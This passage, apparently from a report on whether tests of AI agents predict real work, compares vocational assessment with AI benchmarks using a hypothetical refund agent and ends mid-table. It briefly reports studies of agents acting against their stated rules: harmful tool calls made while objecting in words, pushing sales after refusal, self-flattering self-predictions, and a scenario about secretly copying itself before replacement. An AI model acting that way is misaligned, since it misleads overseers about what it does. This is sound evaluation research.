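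The error of 0.8 probably doesn't account for the fact that retraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others. If each task had 20 runs, chance differences between runs would produce an error of about that size on their own. The result is good evidence that the retrained version is better on these 98 tasks, but weaker evidence that it is better at retail work in general.

### Sixty runs without a failure

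Suppose the agent passes all of its first 60 runs. If its true failure rate were 4.9%, it would pass 60 in a row about one time in 20, so testers usually take 4.9% as the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which gives 5%. The ordinary standard error doesn't help here, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, because it is zero when the scores don't vary.

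The limit applies to different things depending on how the shop divided its 60 runs among requests. The shop could have run 60 random requests once each, 12 random requests five times each, or one random request 60 times.

| 60 passes from | Upper limit for any one request in the test | Upper limit for refund requests in general |
|---|---|---|
| **60 requests, run once each** | 95% | 4.9% |
| **12 requests, run five times each** | 45% | 22% |
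| **1 request, run 60 times** | 4.9% | 95% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which the agent always passes some requests and always fails others. Repeating a request then adds no information, so 12 requests count as 12 results however often the agent runs them. If failures were completely random and equally likely on every request, all three designs would give 4.9%. A tester who has seen no failures can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

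The limit for refunds in general also holds only for requests like those the shop sampled. If it drew all 60 from January, when many people return gifts, the limit may not hold for requests that follow a product recall in June. Even a valid limit may be too high for the shop to accept. With 1,000 refund requests a month, a failure rate of 4.9% would mean 49 mistakes a month. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

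### When repeats are the better choice

Repeating tasks is better than adding new ones when few valid tasks exist. The shop might let its agent handle only 12 standard requests and send everything else to a human. Those 12 are then the whole domain, so the between-task term drops out and the shop can use its entire budget to repeat them. A shop that handles many kinds of request but has reliable marking rules for only 12 should also repeat those, since adding a request with a wrong marking rule would do more harm than good. However, that shop can't claim anything about how its agent handles the other requests.

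Repeats can also be worth buying when tasks are expensive to build. If creating a task costs C and running it once costs R, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

k = √((C/R) × (W/B))

Suppose the shop pays $40 to write and check each request and 50 cents for each run, and its variances are the same as those that Sediqin and colleagues found. The formula gives 4.7, so the shop should run each request about five times. With $2,000, it could afford 47 requests with five runs each, for a standard error of 5.7 points, or 49 requests with one run each, for a standard error of 6.1 points. The improvement is small, but the shop gives up only two requests and also learns which of the other 47 give unreliable results. If it could take ready-made requests from its records for $1 each, the formula would give less than one, and it should run each request once.

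The shop can estimate the variance within and between tasks with a small pilot. If it runs 20 requests twice and the two results differ on four of them, the within-task variance is half of 4/20, or 0.10. With an overall success rate of 80%, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, which leaves about 0.06 between tasks. Twenty requests give only a rough estimate, but that would be enough to show that this agent is much less consistent than the one in the Trust Layer study and that repeats would be more useful.

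The last case is a request where even an occasional failure is costly. Suppose one customer in 200 asks for a refund after the bank has already returned the money, and an agent that misses this refunds it again. A random sample of 60 requests has only about a one in four chance of including such a case. The shop should write one deliberately and repeat it, perhaps 300 times if it wants the limit down to 1%, along with a few variants in case a different bank's wording causes trouble. It should report the result separately, because adding 300 runs of a rare request to the average would hide how the agent does on ordinary ones.

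Anyone who relies on repeats also has to check that each one is a new run. Anand asked each AI judge to mark the same answers three times and found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments were identical, character for character, because the service that passed requests to the models had saved the first reply and kept resending it. A shop whose provider did the same could pay for 300 repeats and get the result of only one run.

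## How is a test of practical competence shown to be valid for work?

A shop that divides its runs well will get a precise score for its refund agent, but that score can still poorly predict how the agent will treat next month's customers. Examiners face the same problem when they certify electricians and hairdressers, because they watch a few hours of work and issue a certificate that employers may rely on for years.

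Psychologist Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A score depends on the tasks, who takes the test and the setting, so the same test can justify one conclusion and not another. The shop's fifty requests might justify the claim that the agent applies the refund policy correctly when customers write clearly, but they might not justify letting it run unsupervised in December.

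Messick names two main threats to an interpretation of test scores. The test may leave out part of the skill, as a refund test with no partial refunds would, or the scores may depend on something besides the skill. For example, a knowledge test that requires too much reading lowers the scores of poor readers, and a reading test with a well-known passage raises the scores of people who already know it. Whether such an influence is irrelevant depends on the conclusion drawn from the scores. An agent's trouble with an unusual date format matters only to a shop whose database uses that format.

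### From a performance to a decision

Michael Kane, another American testing specialist, developed this view into a procedure. The tester writes down every inference that leads from what a candidate did to the decision based on it, then looks for evidence for and against each one. Curcin, Boyle and colleagues explain the procedure in *A validation framework for work-based observational assessment in vocational qualifications* (2014), a study for Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England. The main inferences form a chain.

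| Step | What the tester concludes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | This performance deserves this mark | The marking rule is right, and nothing unfairly helped or hindered the candidate |
| **Generalisation** | The candidate would score about the same on other tasks of the kind tested | The tasks are a fair sample of that kind |
| **Extrapolation** | The candidate will do about as well at work | The tested tasks and the work are alike in the ways that matter |
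| **Decision** | The candidate should get the certificate or the job | The likely results of that decision are acceptable |

Kane treats the case for a test's validity as a chain of steps, in which good evidence for one step can't make up for poor evidence for another. A 1996 version by Crooks, Kane and Cohen has eight steps, from administering the test to its eventual impact, and testers look for threats to validity at each.

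Researchers disagree about whether the decision belongs under validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word then covers two incompatible things, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. Messick includes the consequences of using a test in validity, but he counts a harmful consequence against validity only if a fault in the test causes it. The shop needs both kinds of evidence, whatever it calls them. It helps to keep them separate because an accurate score can still lead to a bad decision.

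### Standard tasks or realistic ones

In 1999, Kane, Crooks and Cohen, as summarised by Curcin and colleagues, described a conflict between generalising from test results to similar tasks and extrapolating from those tasks to the job. A tester can generalise only to the kind of task that the test samples fairly, which is usually much narrower than the job. Using many short, standard tasks makes generalisation safer, but it tends to make the test less like the job. Realistic tasks are more like the job, but they take so long that each candidate can do only a few.

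The shop might run 200 short requests or 20 long conversations for the same money. Customers in the short requests all give an order number and one clear reason. Customers in the long conversations forget the order number, change their minds and bring up old purchases. If the agent succeeds on 80% of either set, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the short requests and 9 for the long conversations. The short requests give a much more precise estimate, but they measure something the shop cares less about.

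Kane and his colleagues suggest standardising the conditions that are also fixed in the real work. For a customer-service agent, the refund policy and the tools are the same for every customer, so the test should keep them the same. Customers' wording and patience vary, and fixing them would make the scores more consistent but weaker evidence of how well the agent does the real work.

Messick thinks the tester is choosing between describing one complex task accurately and being able to draw conclusions about a broad skill, and that it is misleading to call this a trade-off between reliability and validity. Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher, told Curcin and colleagues that a few tasks which bring out all the thinking a job requires are better than many which each capture a little of it. That is good advice about choosing tasks, but the studies of pupils, soldiers and doctors are evidence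 against using only a few. Kane and his colleagues also consider generalisation the weakest step for practical tests, while for objective tests they think extrapolation needs more attention.

### German examinations: one whole piece of work

Germany has 325 recognised occupations, and most of its apprentices split their time between a company and a vocational school. Rüschoff's *Competence assessment in German vocational education and training* describes their final examinations. It was written for an OECD project on whether such examinations could also test machines.

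The case for extrapolating from test results to performance at work begins with the curriculum. National documents set out what apprentices must learn at school and at work, and examiners write tasks to match them, with help from people in the trade. If the documents describe the job correctly and the tasks match the documents, the tasks should resemble the job. Scoring relies partly on an examination board of at least three qualified members, with equal numbers representing employers and employees and at least one vocational teacher. This should make it harder for one person's preferences to decide a result.

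The tasks often follow one piece of work from start to finish. In a 2017 examination for advanced manufacturing technicians, everything concerned a machine called a disk separator. Apprentices had six and a half hours to build part of it from technical drawings, while examiners asked short questions about the work. The apprentices then had 90 minutes to answer written questions about the same drawings. The practical and written parts each counted for half the grade. The work itself made up 85% of the practical mark, the test report 10% and the discussion 5%.

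Rüschoff points out that a finished task of this kind is meaningful in itself. An apprentice who builds a working module has at least shown that they can build that module, whereas a puzzle in an intelligence test is useful to an employer only if a theory connects puzzles with work.

The weakness is that the test covers only one case, a single separator. The board awards marks for many separate things, but all within the same scenario, so an apprentice who happens to have built something similar has an advantage throughout. An apprentice may also lose marks more than once for an early mistake if later results depend on it. The German approach therefore favours extrapolation, and evidence from other practical tests suggests that generalisation may suffer.

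Even the match with the curriculum needs checking. Winther and Klotz analysed the final examinations of 1,768 apprentices in commercial occupations and found them clearly aligned with the job overall. However, goods and services took up only about 20% of the examination, compared with about half of the curriculum and a third of the practical training, so an apprentice who was weak in that area could still get a good total. The scores were also less reliable for very weak and very strong apprentices than for average ones. If the pass mark falls among the weaker apprentices, the scores will be less reliable where examiners have to decide who passes.

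### English qualifications: ordinary work, observed

In England's competence-based qualifications, an assessor watches the candidate do real work, or inspects what the candidate has made, and judges each item on a list as "achieved" or "not yet achieved". Curcin and colleagues studied this method at City and Guilds, which awards such qualifications. They acknowledge that, as its employees, they might be tempted to judge it leniently.

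Extrapolation looks strong here because the assessed tasks are part of the job itself. Generalisation is harder to defend, since the assessor sees only the work that happens to come up. Many qualifications therefore state the range of conditions that the evidence must cover. A City and Guilds plumbing unit, for example, requires candidates to fit both copper and plastic pipework, and to connect pipes to cold water, hot water, central heating and sanitation systems.

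A list like this prevents obvious gaps, but it doesn't show that a candidate who once fitted a plastic pipe correctly would do so every time, or guarantee that assessors will agree on what the items mean. Alison Wolf, a critic of the system, argued that its designers first wrote performance criteria, then added ranges to clarify the criteria, then added more lists to clarify the ranges. Even then, she wrote, assessors could honestly apply the word "competence" to very different behaviour.

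How much evidence is sufficient also depends on how much of the candidate's work the assessor has already seen. In a hair salon, the assessor may have trained the candidate and worked alongside them for months, and may be sure of the result before the formal observation begins. Those months make it much safer to generalise about the candidate's competence, although the formal observation doesn't record them. A visiting assessor sees far less of the candidate's work and often has to rely on witnesses.

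Familiarity can weaken the scoring step, however. Colley and Jarvis found signs that assessors passed candidates they saw as "good blokes", even when these candidates hadn't met every criterion in the required way. Verifiers from the training centre and the awarding organisation are supposed to catch such problems, but Eraut and colleagues reported in 1996 that verifiers paid more attention to the paperwork than to the judgments. When Curcin and colleagues wrote, City and Guilds visited low-risk centres once a year.

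Curcin and colleagues built these concerns into a framework based on Kane's chain. It runs from a description of the work, through scoring, generalisation and extrapolation, to how the observations contribute to the final qualification. For each step, it lists the assumptions, the ways they could fail and the evidence that might show whether they hold. The framework is a plan for gathering evidence, and Curcin and colleagues recommend a full pilot before anyone relies on it.

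They also question whether real work is always the best test. A normal day may give a good plumber no chance to show a difficult skill, so they suggest that carefully designed simulations could test the skills that observation misses. They know of no study that has directly compared workplace observation with simulation in these qualifications, either before or after observation was introduced in the 1990s. The best support comes from medicine, where several studies found that doctors' performance under controlled conditions didn't reliably predict what they did day to day.

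### Do good scores predict good work?

Both systems rely mainly on content coverage, the argument that a test is valid because its tasks match the work. Testing whether people with higher scores go on to do better work is less common. In 2019, Rüschoff reviewed methods for assessing vocational competence in Germany and found that most of their developers had relied on content coverage. For about 22% of the methods, researchers had also compared the scores with those from other tests, mostly to see whether they agreed with tests of the same skill or differed from tests of other skills.

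Rüschoff found few results on whether test scores predicted later performance, and couldn't tell whether the studies hadn't been done or hadn't been published. She still expects practical tasks to predict job performance because they closely resemble the work apprentices will later do. That is plausible, but a test that resembles the job can still predict performance poorly if it omits part of the job. Only 9% of the methods in her review measured personal competences, such as social and communication skills, although she considers these equally relevant in most occupations.

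Employers also use practical tests to choose staff. In a work-sample test, an applicant does a small piece of the job, such as handling three refund requests. Rüschoff describes such tasks as widely recognised and successful in selection. It is harder to say how well they predict job performance, and researchers disagree about how to correct the results.

The main difficulty is that an employer can measure the job performance only of the people it hires. If the shop hires only applicants with high scores, those people will differ little in their scores, and the correlation between scores and later performance will be lower than it would have been among all the applicants. The usual correction is

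corrected correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. If r is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.33 when u is 1.1 and 0.47 when u is 1.7. A researcher who doesn't know how applicants scored has to estimate u, and a high estimate makes the test look much better.

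Researchers also correct for unreliable ratings of job performance by dividing the correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.42. A corrected figure estimates how well the test would predict job performance under better research conditions, so anyone comparing two kinds of test needs to know which corrections each figure includes.

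They also need to know what "good work" meant. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes a long debate over how to measure job performance, including whether to use one measure or several. An employee who pays refunds correctly may be slow or may upset customers, so a test could predict accuracy, speed or customer satisfaction without predicting the other two.

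Someone testing AI agents can avoid part of the problem. The shop could give each day's real requests to every agent it considered, including those it rejected, and record what each would have done, without letting any of them actually pay anyone. It would then have results for all the "applicants". These would show how well the test scores predicted decisions on real requests, though not how customers would have replied to each agent.

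### The chain for the refund agent

| Step | What repeats supply | What varied tasks supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | Signs of erratic marking | Requests on which the marking rule fails | A check by staff that passes are really correct refunds |
| **Generalisation** | How consistently the agent handles each tested request | How well it handles other requests of the same kind | Evidence that the requests are a fair sample |
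| **Extrapolation** | Very little | Whether success survives changes that real customers would bring | Results with real customers |
| **Decision** | The risk that a familiar request goes wrong | Which requests to send to a human | What mistakes cost and how often staff catch them |

Scoring needs checking even when a program does the marking. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found faulty tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The refund test could have the same fault. When a customer asks for a refund on day 31, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that never replies would also leave the database unchanged. The shop should run a do-nothing agent through its test and tighten the marking rule for any request the agent passes.

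Using simulated customers weakens the extrapolation from test results to real work. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Testing with them overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on challenging ones. Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, so even a correct average could hide poor service to some customers.

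More simulated requests wouldn't correct any of this. Cronbach suggested choosing the next study by how uncertain the answer is, how much the study would settle, what it would cost and how much it would help people agree. By those standards, a shop that has already run several hundred simulated requests should probably test the agent on fifty real ones next, with an employee approving each refund before it goes out.

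Whether to use an agent depends on facts that a test score doesn't include, such as the cost of a mistake. Suppose the agent gets 80% of 1,000 monthly requests right and costs 50 cents per request, while staff get 95% right and cost $4 per request. If each mistake costs the shop $15, the monthly total is $3,500 with the agent and $4,750 with staff. If each mistake costs $30, the totals are $6,500 and $5,500. The agent's score is equally accurate in both cases, but the shop should choose the agent in the first and staff in the second.

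### Competing proposals for AI

Several groups brought these ideas into AI testing in 2025. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes three of them. Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in how they measured what they were meant to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues proposed matching each test to the specific claims people make from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions that a benchmark must meet before anyone draws scientific conclusions from it. All three groups assume that a tester must defend a particular claim and that bigger claims need more evidence.

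Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Messick and Kane offer too little help with defining a capability. He wants researchers to begin with a nomological network, which describes how the capability should relate to particular tasks and to other capabilities. For "reasoning", he would take the network from a leading theory of human intelligence, which links reasoning to tasks such as continuing a number sequence and to abilities such as working memory. Results that fit the network support the benchmark's validity. Freiesleben accepts that a network of human abilities may not fit language models, but he thinks it keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning.

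Reynolds replies that defining a capability well doesn't make a test score valid for the workplace. Even if a benchmark measures reasoning, the result may not hold once a company adds a database and human reviewers to the model. He also cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires designed for people. The answers showed the correlations that theory predicts, such as 0.47 between sexism and racism. Reynolds regards this as evidence about what the questionnaires measure, but not about how the models behave in use.

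Such maps are also hard to check because two benchmarks can correlate when larger models do better on both, whether or not they measure the same ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a large public leaderboard and found that the standard statistical methods from psychology produced "capabilities" that mostly tracked model size. Kearns developed a method that separates size from capability, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a rival method, though predicting benchmark scores is still far from predicting performance at work.

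The dispute matters less for the shop than for someone who claims that a model can reason. Kane himself thought that theoretical qualities usually need a nomological network, but he treated directly observable ones differently. Whether $54.04 reached the right card can be observed directly.

Caban and Reynolds disagree about whether a tester can give the whole chain a single score. Caban estimates how much validity survives the writing of the tasks, the simulation of users and the marking, then multiplies the three estimates. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% is left. He presents this as a rule of thumb, not a proven result. The calculation is a useful reminder that losses compound, but he couldn't measure the marking stage for any benchmark he examined, so it can't yet be completed for a real test. Reynolds rejects any single score for the strength of an argument because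 it would hide which step had failed.

### When two sound results don't combine

People often link a test to work by combining separate studies, one about the model and another about the workplace. Reynolds argues that both studies can be sound and still not support the conclusion someone draws from them together.

Sometimes the evidence for a claim supports only part of it. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on authoritative databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested two leading products, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The databases may have been excellent, but the sellers had no evidence about how the tools used them.

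The harder case is when the studies do meet. Suppose the shop compares two agents on the same requests, and has staff check every refund before it goes out. Agent A gets 5% of requests wrong and agent B gets 20% wrong. A separate analysis of the same requests shows that staff catch 80% of all the mistakes. The shop might conclude that 1% of A's requests and 4% of B's will still end in a wrong refund. The correct calculation, though, is

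wrong refunds paid = share of requests the agent gets wrong × share of that agent's mistakes that staff miss

The 80% is an average over both agents, and their mistakes may be of different kinds.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests it gets wrong** | 5% | 20% |
| **Its mistakes that staff catch** | 40% | 90% |
| **Requests that end in a wrong refund** | 3% | 2% |

B's mistakes might be absurd amounts that anyone would notice, while A's might be refunds of the right amount to an old card. Staff still catch 20 of every 25 mistakes overall, so both studies are correct, but the agent with the better test score causes more wrong refunds. The shop could find this out from its existing data if it had kept each agent's results separately, but it would need to run the study again if it had saved only the overall 80%.

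Reynolds points out that the shop may not need the longer chain. It can sample its own requests, have its staff and one agent handle them together, and count the wrong refunds that remain. The result supports using that agent, with the same staff checks, on similar requests. It doesn't show that the agent is competent at refunds in general or that the original test was valid, and the shop would need new evidence if it changed the model or stopped checking.

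## What do questions about hypothetical situations add?

A trial on fifty real refund requests probably won't include a customer who has paid twice for the same order. Asking the agent what it would do in that case is much easier than waiting for one to turn up or deliberately overcharging someone. People who assess human workers also ask hypothetical questions about events that are too rare, dangerous or expensive to observe.

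Hypothetical questions also help because correct work doesn't show that an agent knows why it was correct. An agent may refund a water bottle correctly while reading the shop's 30-day return limit as 30 working days. If the shop asks for the last day the customer could have returned the bottle, the agent will name a date about twelve days too late.

### Questions in vocational assessment

German examiners can question apprentices while they work. Rüschoff describes the formats in a 2013 recommendation from Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training. One, the situational expert discussion, takes place "during the completion of work samples or work tasks" and covers the apprentice's procedure, problem solving and solutions. An examiner might ask an apprentice who is wiring a control cabinet why they tested one connection first, or what they would have done if the meter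 had read zero. The apprentice has little to imagine because the cabinet is in front of them. Another format, the case-related expert discussion, can deal with a task the apprentice has only read about.

In Britain, ConstructionSkills' *Consolidated Assessment Strategy for Construction and the Built Environment* (2016) required workplace evidence for every assessment criterion. For materials and conditions that didn't come up on site, its standard wording was that "knowledge evidence must be provided to cover the remaining items of scope/range". Assessors could get this evidence by questioning the candidate. For example, a roofer who had worked only with slate might answer questions about clay tiles.

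For rare but critical events, ConstructionSkills let candidates deal with a simulated event instead if the unit allowed it, for example when the work was hazardous or when a process such as a shutdown happened only once a year. Under special rules for apprentices who couldn't get enough workplace evidence during the recession, centres weren't supposed to tell them exactly which contingencies to expect. So under the British rules, questions could extend what a candidate had already shown at work but couldn't replace it.

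Australia's Standards for Registered Training Organisations 2015 required evidence that learners could use their skills in other similar situations. Australian guidance also counts "contingency management", or dealing with irregularities and breakdowns in routine, as one of four parts of competence. An assessor can test it by asking a "what if" question or staging a problem. In *Assessing in VET*, a review of Australian vocational assessment, Gillis and Bateman (1999) support combining knowledge tests with practical ones because competent work needs both knowledge and skill. But they found very little empirical research on competency-based assessment, and their questions for further study included whether competence carries over beyond the assessment.

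### Knowing, knowing how, showing and doing

In 1990, the medical educator George Miller distinguished four things that an examiner of doctors might test. These distinctions are easy to apply to the refund agent.

| Miller's level | What the refund agent does | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows** | States the 30-day rule | A factual question |
| **Knows how** | Works out what the rule means for a described customer | A hypothetical question |
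| **Shows how** | Handles that customer in a simulated shop | A simulated task |
| **Does** | Handles such customers in ordinary work | Records of real refunds |

A hypothetical question tests the second level, but employers usually want to know about the fourth. When British assessors accept an answer about clay tiles, they assume that a roofer who does good work with slate and knows how to fit clay tiles would also fit them well. That assumption is reasonable for a roofer with years of similar work. It is harder to justify for an AI agent, which may have learned to describe a job from millions of pages of text without ever having done it.

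### Do people's answers predict their work?

Employers also use hypothetical questions to predict which applicants will do the job best. In a situational interview, interviewers describe the same problems to every applicant and score the replies against sample answers they agreed on in advance. A situational judgement test presents problems in writing, usually with several possible responses for the applicant to choose from or rate.

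In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed earlier meta-analyses, which combine many separate studies. They estimate a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.26 for situational judgement tests. If the scores follow a bell curve, an applicant in the top half on the interview has about a 64% chance of being in the top half for job performance, compared with about 58% for an applicant in the top half on the judgement test.

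The 0.42 covers structured interviews of all kinds, including those that ask what applicants did in past jobs. In an earlier meta-analysis, Taylor and Small (2002) estimated 0.45 for hypothetical questions and 0.56 for questions about past behaviour. They used older statistical corrections, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.42.

Sackett and colleagues' estimate for work-sample tests is only 0.33, so asking people what they would do isn't clearly a worse way to predict their job performance than watching them work. But these correlations show only that applicants who give better answers tend to do better work, which can be true even if they don't act as they said they would. McDaniel and colleagues (2007) found that judgement tests predict performance about equally well whether they ask what applicants *would* do or what they *should* do. The answers may be useful mainly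 because they reveal knowledge and habits that also affect people's work, and we can't assume that the same link exists in a language model.

### One skill tested in four ways

In a 1993 report, Shavelson and colleagues more directly compared describing a task with doing it. They gave two science tasks, the sealed electrical boxes and the sow bugs, to 186 pupils aged about 10 to 12. Experts scored the pupils during the experiments and separately scored the pupils' notebooks. The pupils also did both tasks in a computer simulation and answered short written questions about how to plan the experiments or interpret the results.

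The average score out of 6 was 3.90 on the computer, 3.35 under observation, 3.21 for the notebooks and 1.85 for the short answers. The short answers may have scored lower partly because markers graded them only as right or wrong, while giving credit for procedures as well as conclusions on the other three methods.

The average agreement between methods was 0.42, on a scale where 1 means they rank pupils identically. Observation and notebooks agreed with each other much more closely, with correlations of 0.84 for the boxes and 0.71 for the bugs, so the other methods must have lowered the average.

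The calculation of the 0.42 also counts it as error when a pupil does better on one task than on the other, whichever method the examiner uses, so the figure isn't a plain correlation between methods. If those differences between tasks are left out, the report's variances give an agreement of about 0.60. The variances also imply that agreement would rise to about 0.86 if pupils did an unlimited number of tasks by each method. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from using only two tasks, and less of it from a lasting difference between pupils who can do science and pupils who can write about it.

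These results are weak evidence against questioning adults aloud. A child who misreads a written question loses the mark, while an examiner beside a workbench can rephrase the question and ask for reasons. Adults are also usually discussing familiar work. The study does show that testers should compare two methods before substituting one for the other. That applies to simulations too, since these pupils scored higher on the computer than with real equipment.

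### What language models say and what they do

A tester can give an AI model the same case first as a question and then as a situation to act in. Qin and Zhao (2026) did this in *R2A-Sales* with sales agents for three invented businesses that sold software, household energy and training courses. In the question, the model received a rule, the facts and one request from a customer. In the matching conversation, the rule and facts were the same, but the agent also had a sales goal, a set of tools and up to six turns with a simulated customer. Eight models each completed 912 of these pairs once, all in Chinese. The pairs were variations on only 19 basic cases.

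| Model | Complied when asked | Finished the conversation safely | Broke a serious rule in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | 97.4% | 7.5% | 91.7% |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 97.7% | 17.3% | 79.4% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 99.1% | 11.0% | 88.6% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 95.5% | 3.0% | 67.8% |

The eight models' compliance was 89.9% to 99.1% on the hypothetical questions, but only 3.0% to 17.3% of conversations ended safely. In response to one question, GPT-5 mini correctly told a customer which tuition price was confirmed and which future fees were not. In the matching conversation, it offered again to check the fees after the customer had asked it to stop selling. Carrying on after a customer had said no was by far the most common failure.

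The gap between knowing and doing is probably smaller than measured. An agent that broke no rule but ran out of turns got no credit for the conversation, although this happened in only about 5% of runs. A conversation also gives an agent more chances to fail than a single question does. An agent with a 25% chance of breaking the rule on each turn would break it at least once in 82% of six-turn conversations. Another language model identified many of the violations, and Qin and Zhao published no comparison of its judgments with those of human judges.

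The sales goal also mattered. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a neutral goal instead, the share of its conversations with a serious violation fell from 67.8% to 53.6%. A refund agent has no sales target, so its gap may be smaller. Newer and larger models might also do better, since none of the eight is a current flagship.

Words and actions agreed much more often in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026). When asked beforehand whether they would comply with their rules, all three models gave a strong commitment in every run. They then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the commitment was always the same, it couldn't help predict which runs would fail. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that questions about specific situations might be more informative. Qin and Zhao did ask specific questions, and the models still answered almost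 all of them correctly.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether 12 models could predict their own behaviour. They asked each model how often it would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then compared the predictions with measured rates in nine tests, some of which used simulated customer service. When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, which is almost no relationship. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

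Even that improvement had little to do with self-knowledge. When the researchers asked the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. When the models had only the description, they also predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of what it would do is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave, biased in the model's favour.

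Some results were better. When shown the exact questions, models predicted which school subjects they would find hard with a correlation of 0.43. Blandfort and Pawar also cite five studies in which a model's stated preferences or values predicted its behaviour in particular settings. And a shop that questions an agent usually wants to find out whether the agent knows what a rule requires, which is different from whether it can predict how often it will break the rule.

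Human applicants' accounts of past jobs are at least as informative as their answers about hypothetical situations, but a shop doesn't need to ask its agent for such an account and would do better to read the agent's logs itself. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past results, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did next. Predictions by a different model given the same records reached 0.28.

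### Why a good answer may not lead to a good action

An agent's words can contradict its actions in the same run. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that use tools, examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting to it in words. The rate was about 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. Someone who read only the models' text could have counted these cases as safe.

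Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answering a question differs too much from acting as an agent for one to substitute for the other. An agent has to find the important facts among a mass of other information, whereas a question is short and states them. The agent also has to build a plan out of small steps and adapt it as things change, rather than choose from the options that a question often lists. The model may also reason differently as an agent because the scaffold gives it a memory and prompts it to plan.

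In one of their examples, a model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then has to say whether it will. The corresponding agent would see chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update, none of which mention copying. They call their evidence preliminary, and they are concerned with broad claims about safety, not with refunds. But the same difference affects the refund agent, because a question about a double charge reveals the charge, while the agent has to notice it.

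*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists three possible explanations for gaps between knowing and doing. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unless prompted, or have the relevant information but not connect it to its choice of action. The survey discusses these explanations in relation to social reasoning, where models can often work out what someone else believes but fail to act on it. Prompting the model to think about the other person first helps, which supports the second explanation. If the same is true of the shop, a reminder in the scaffold might work better than a longer policy.

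The problem can also arise between deciding and acting. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared when four models needed a tool with when they called one. The two didn't match in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. Most mismatches arose after the model had judged whether it needed the tool.

Sometimes an agent fails simply because it lacks a tool. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an agent for bank disputes whose written policy covered a step that it had no tool to carry out. In one case, it checked the customer's identity and recognised the type of dispute, then handed the customer over without filing anything. It could have passed a test of its policy knowledge, but it could not have finished the job without the missing tool.

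### A duplicate payment, first as a question

Suppose the customer with the water bottle has paid $54.04 twice, and the agent discovers this halfway through the return. The shop now owes $108.08. Its policy requires a human to approve any refund above $100 but doesn't specify whether two refunds of $54.04 count as one. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns about cases like this, where the policy supports more than one action but the marking rule accepts only one. An agent that made two separate refunds would lose marks because of a fault in the policy.

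So the shop has to set its refund policy before it tests any agent. Under this policy, the agent must check the payment record before every refund. If the total owed is above $100, the agent must hand the case to a human without paying anything.

The shop can then ask the agent: "You are refunding a $54.04 bottle that arrived nine days ago, and you find that the customer paid twice. What do you do?" The agent should say it would add up the two payments and hand the case over. If it says it would issue two refunds, either it hasn't understood the limit or the policy is still unclear. The shop can also easily ask what changes if the bottle cost $40, or if the second payment is still pending.

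The best reason to ask hypothetical questions is that the answers can reveal missing knowledge within minutes. But a good answer doesn't show whether the agent would have looked at the payment record on its own.

### The same payment as an event

To find out, the shop adds a second payment to its simulated database. The customer doesn't know about it and asks only to return the bottle. The agent checks the delivery date and tells the customer that the return is within the limit. It should then open the payment record and change its plan.

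The shop can make this easier or harder in steps, as *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) does with a simulated mailbox. In one version, a note explains the conflict the model faces. In the next, there is no note, but the messages are already open. In the last, the model has to open the messages itself. Here is how the refund agent might do on similar versions, with 20 runs of each.

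| Version | What the agent has to do | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Say what the policy requires | 19 of 20 |
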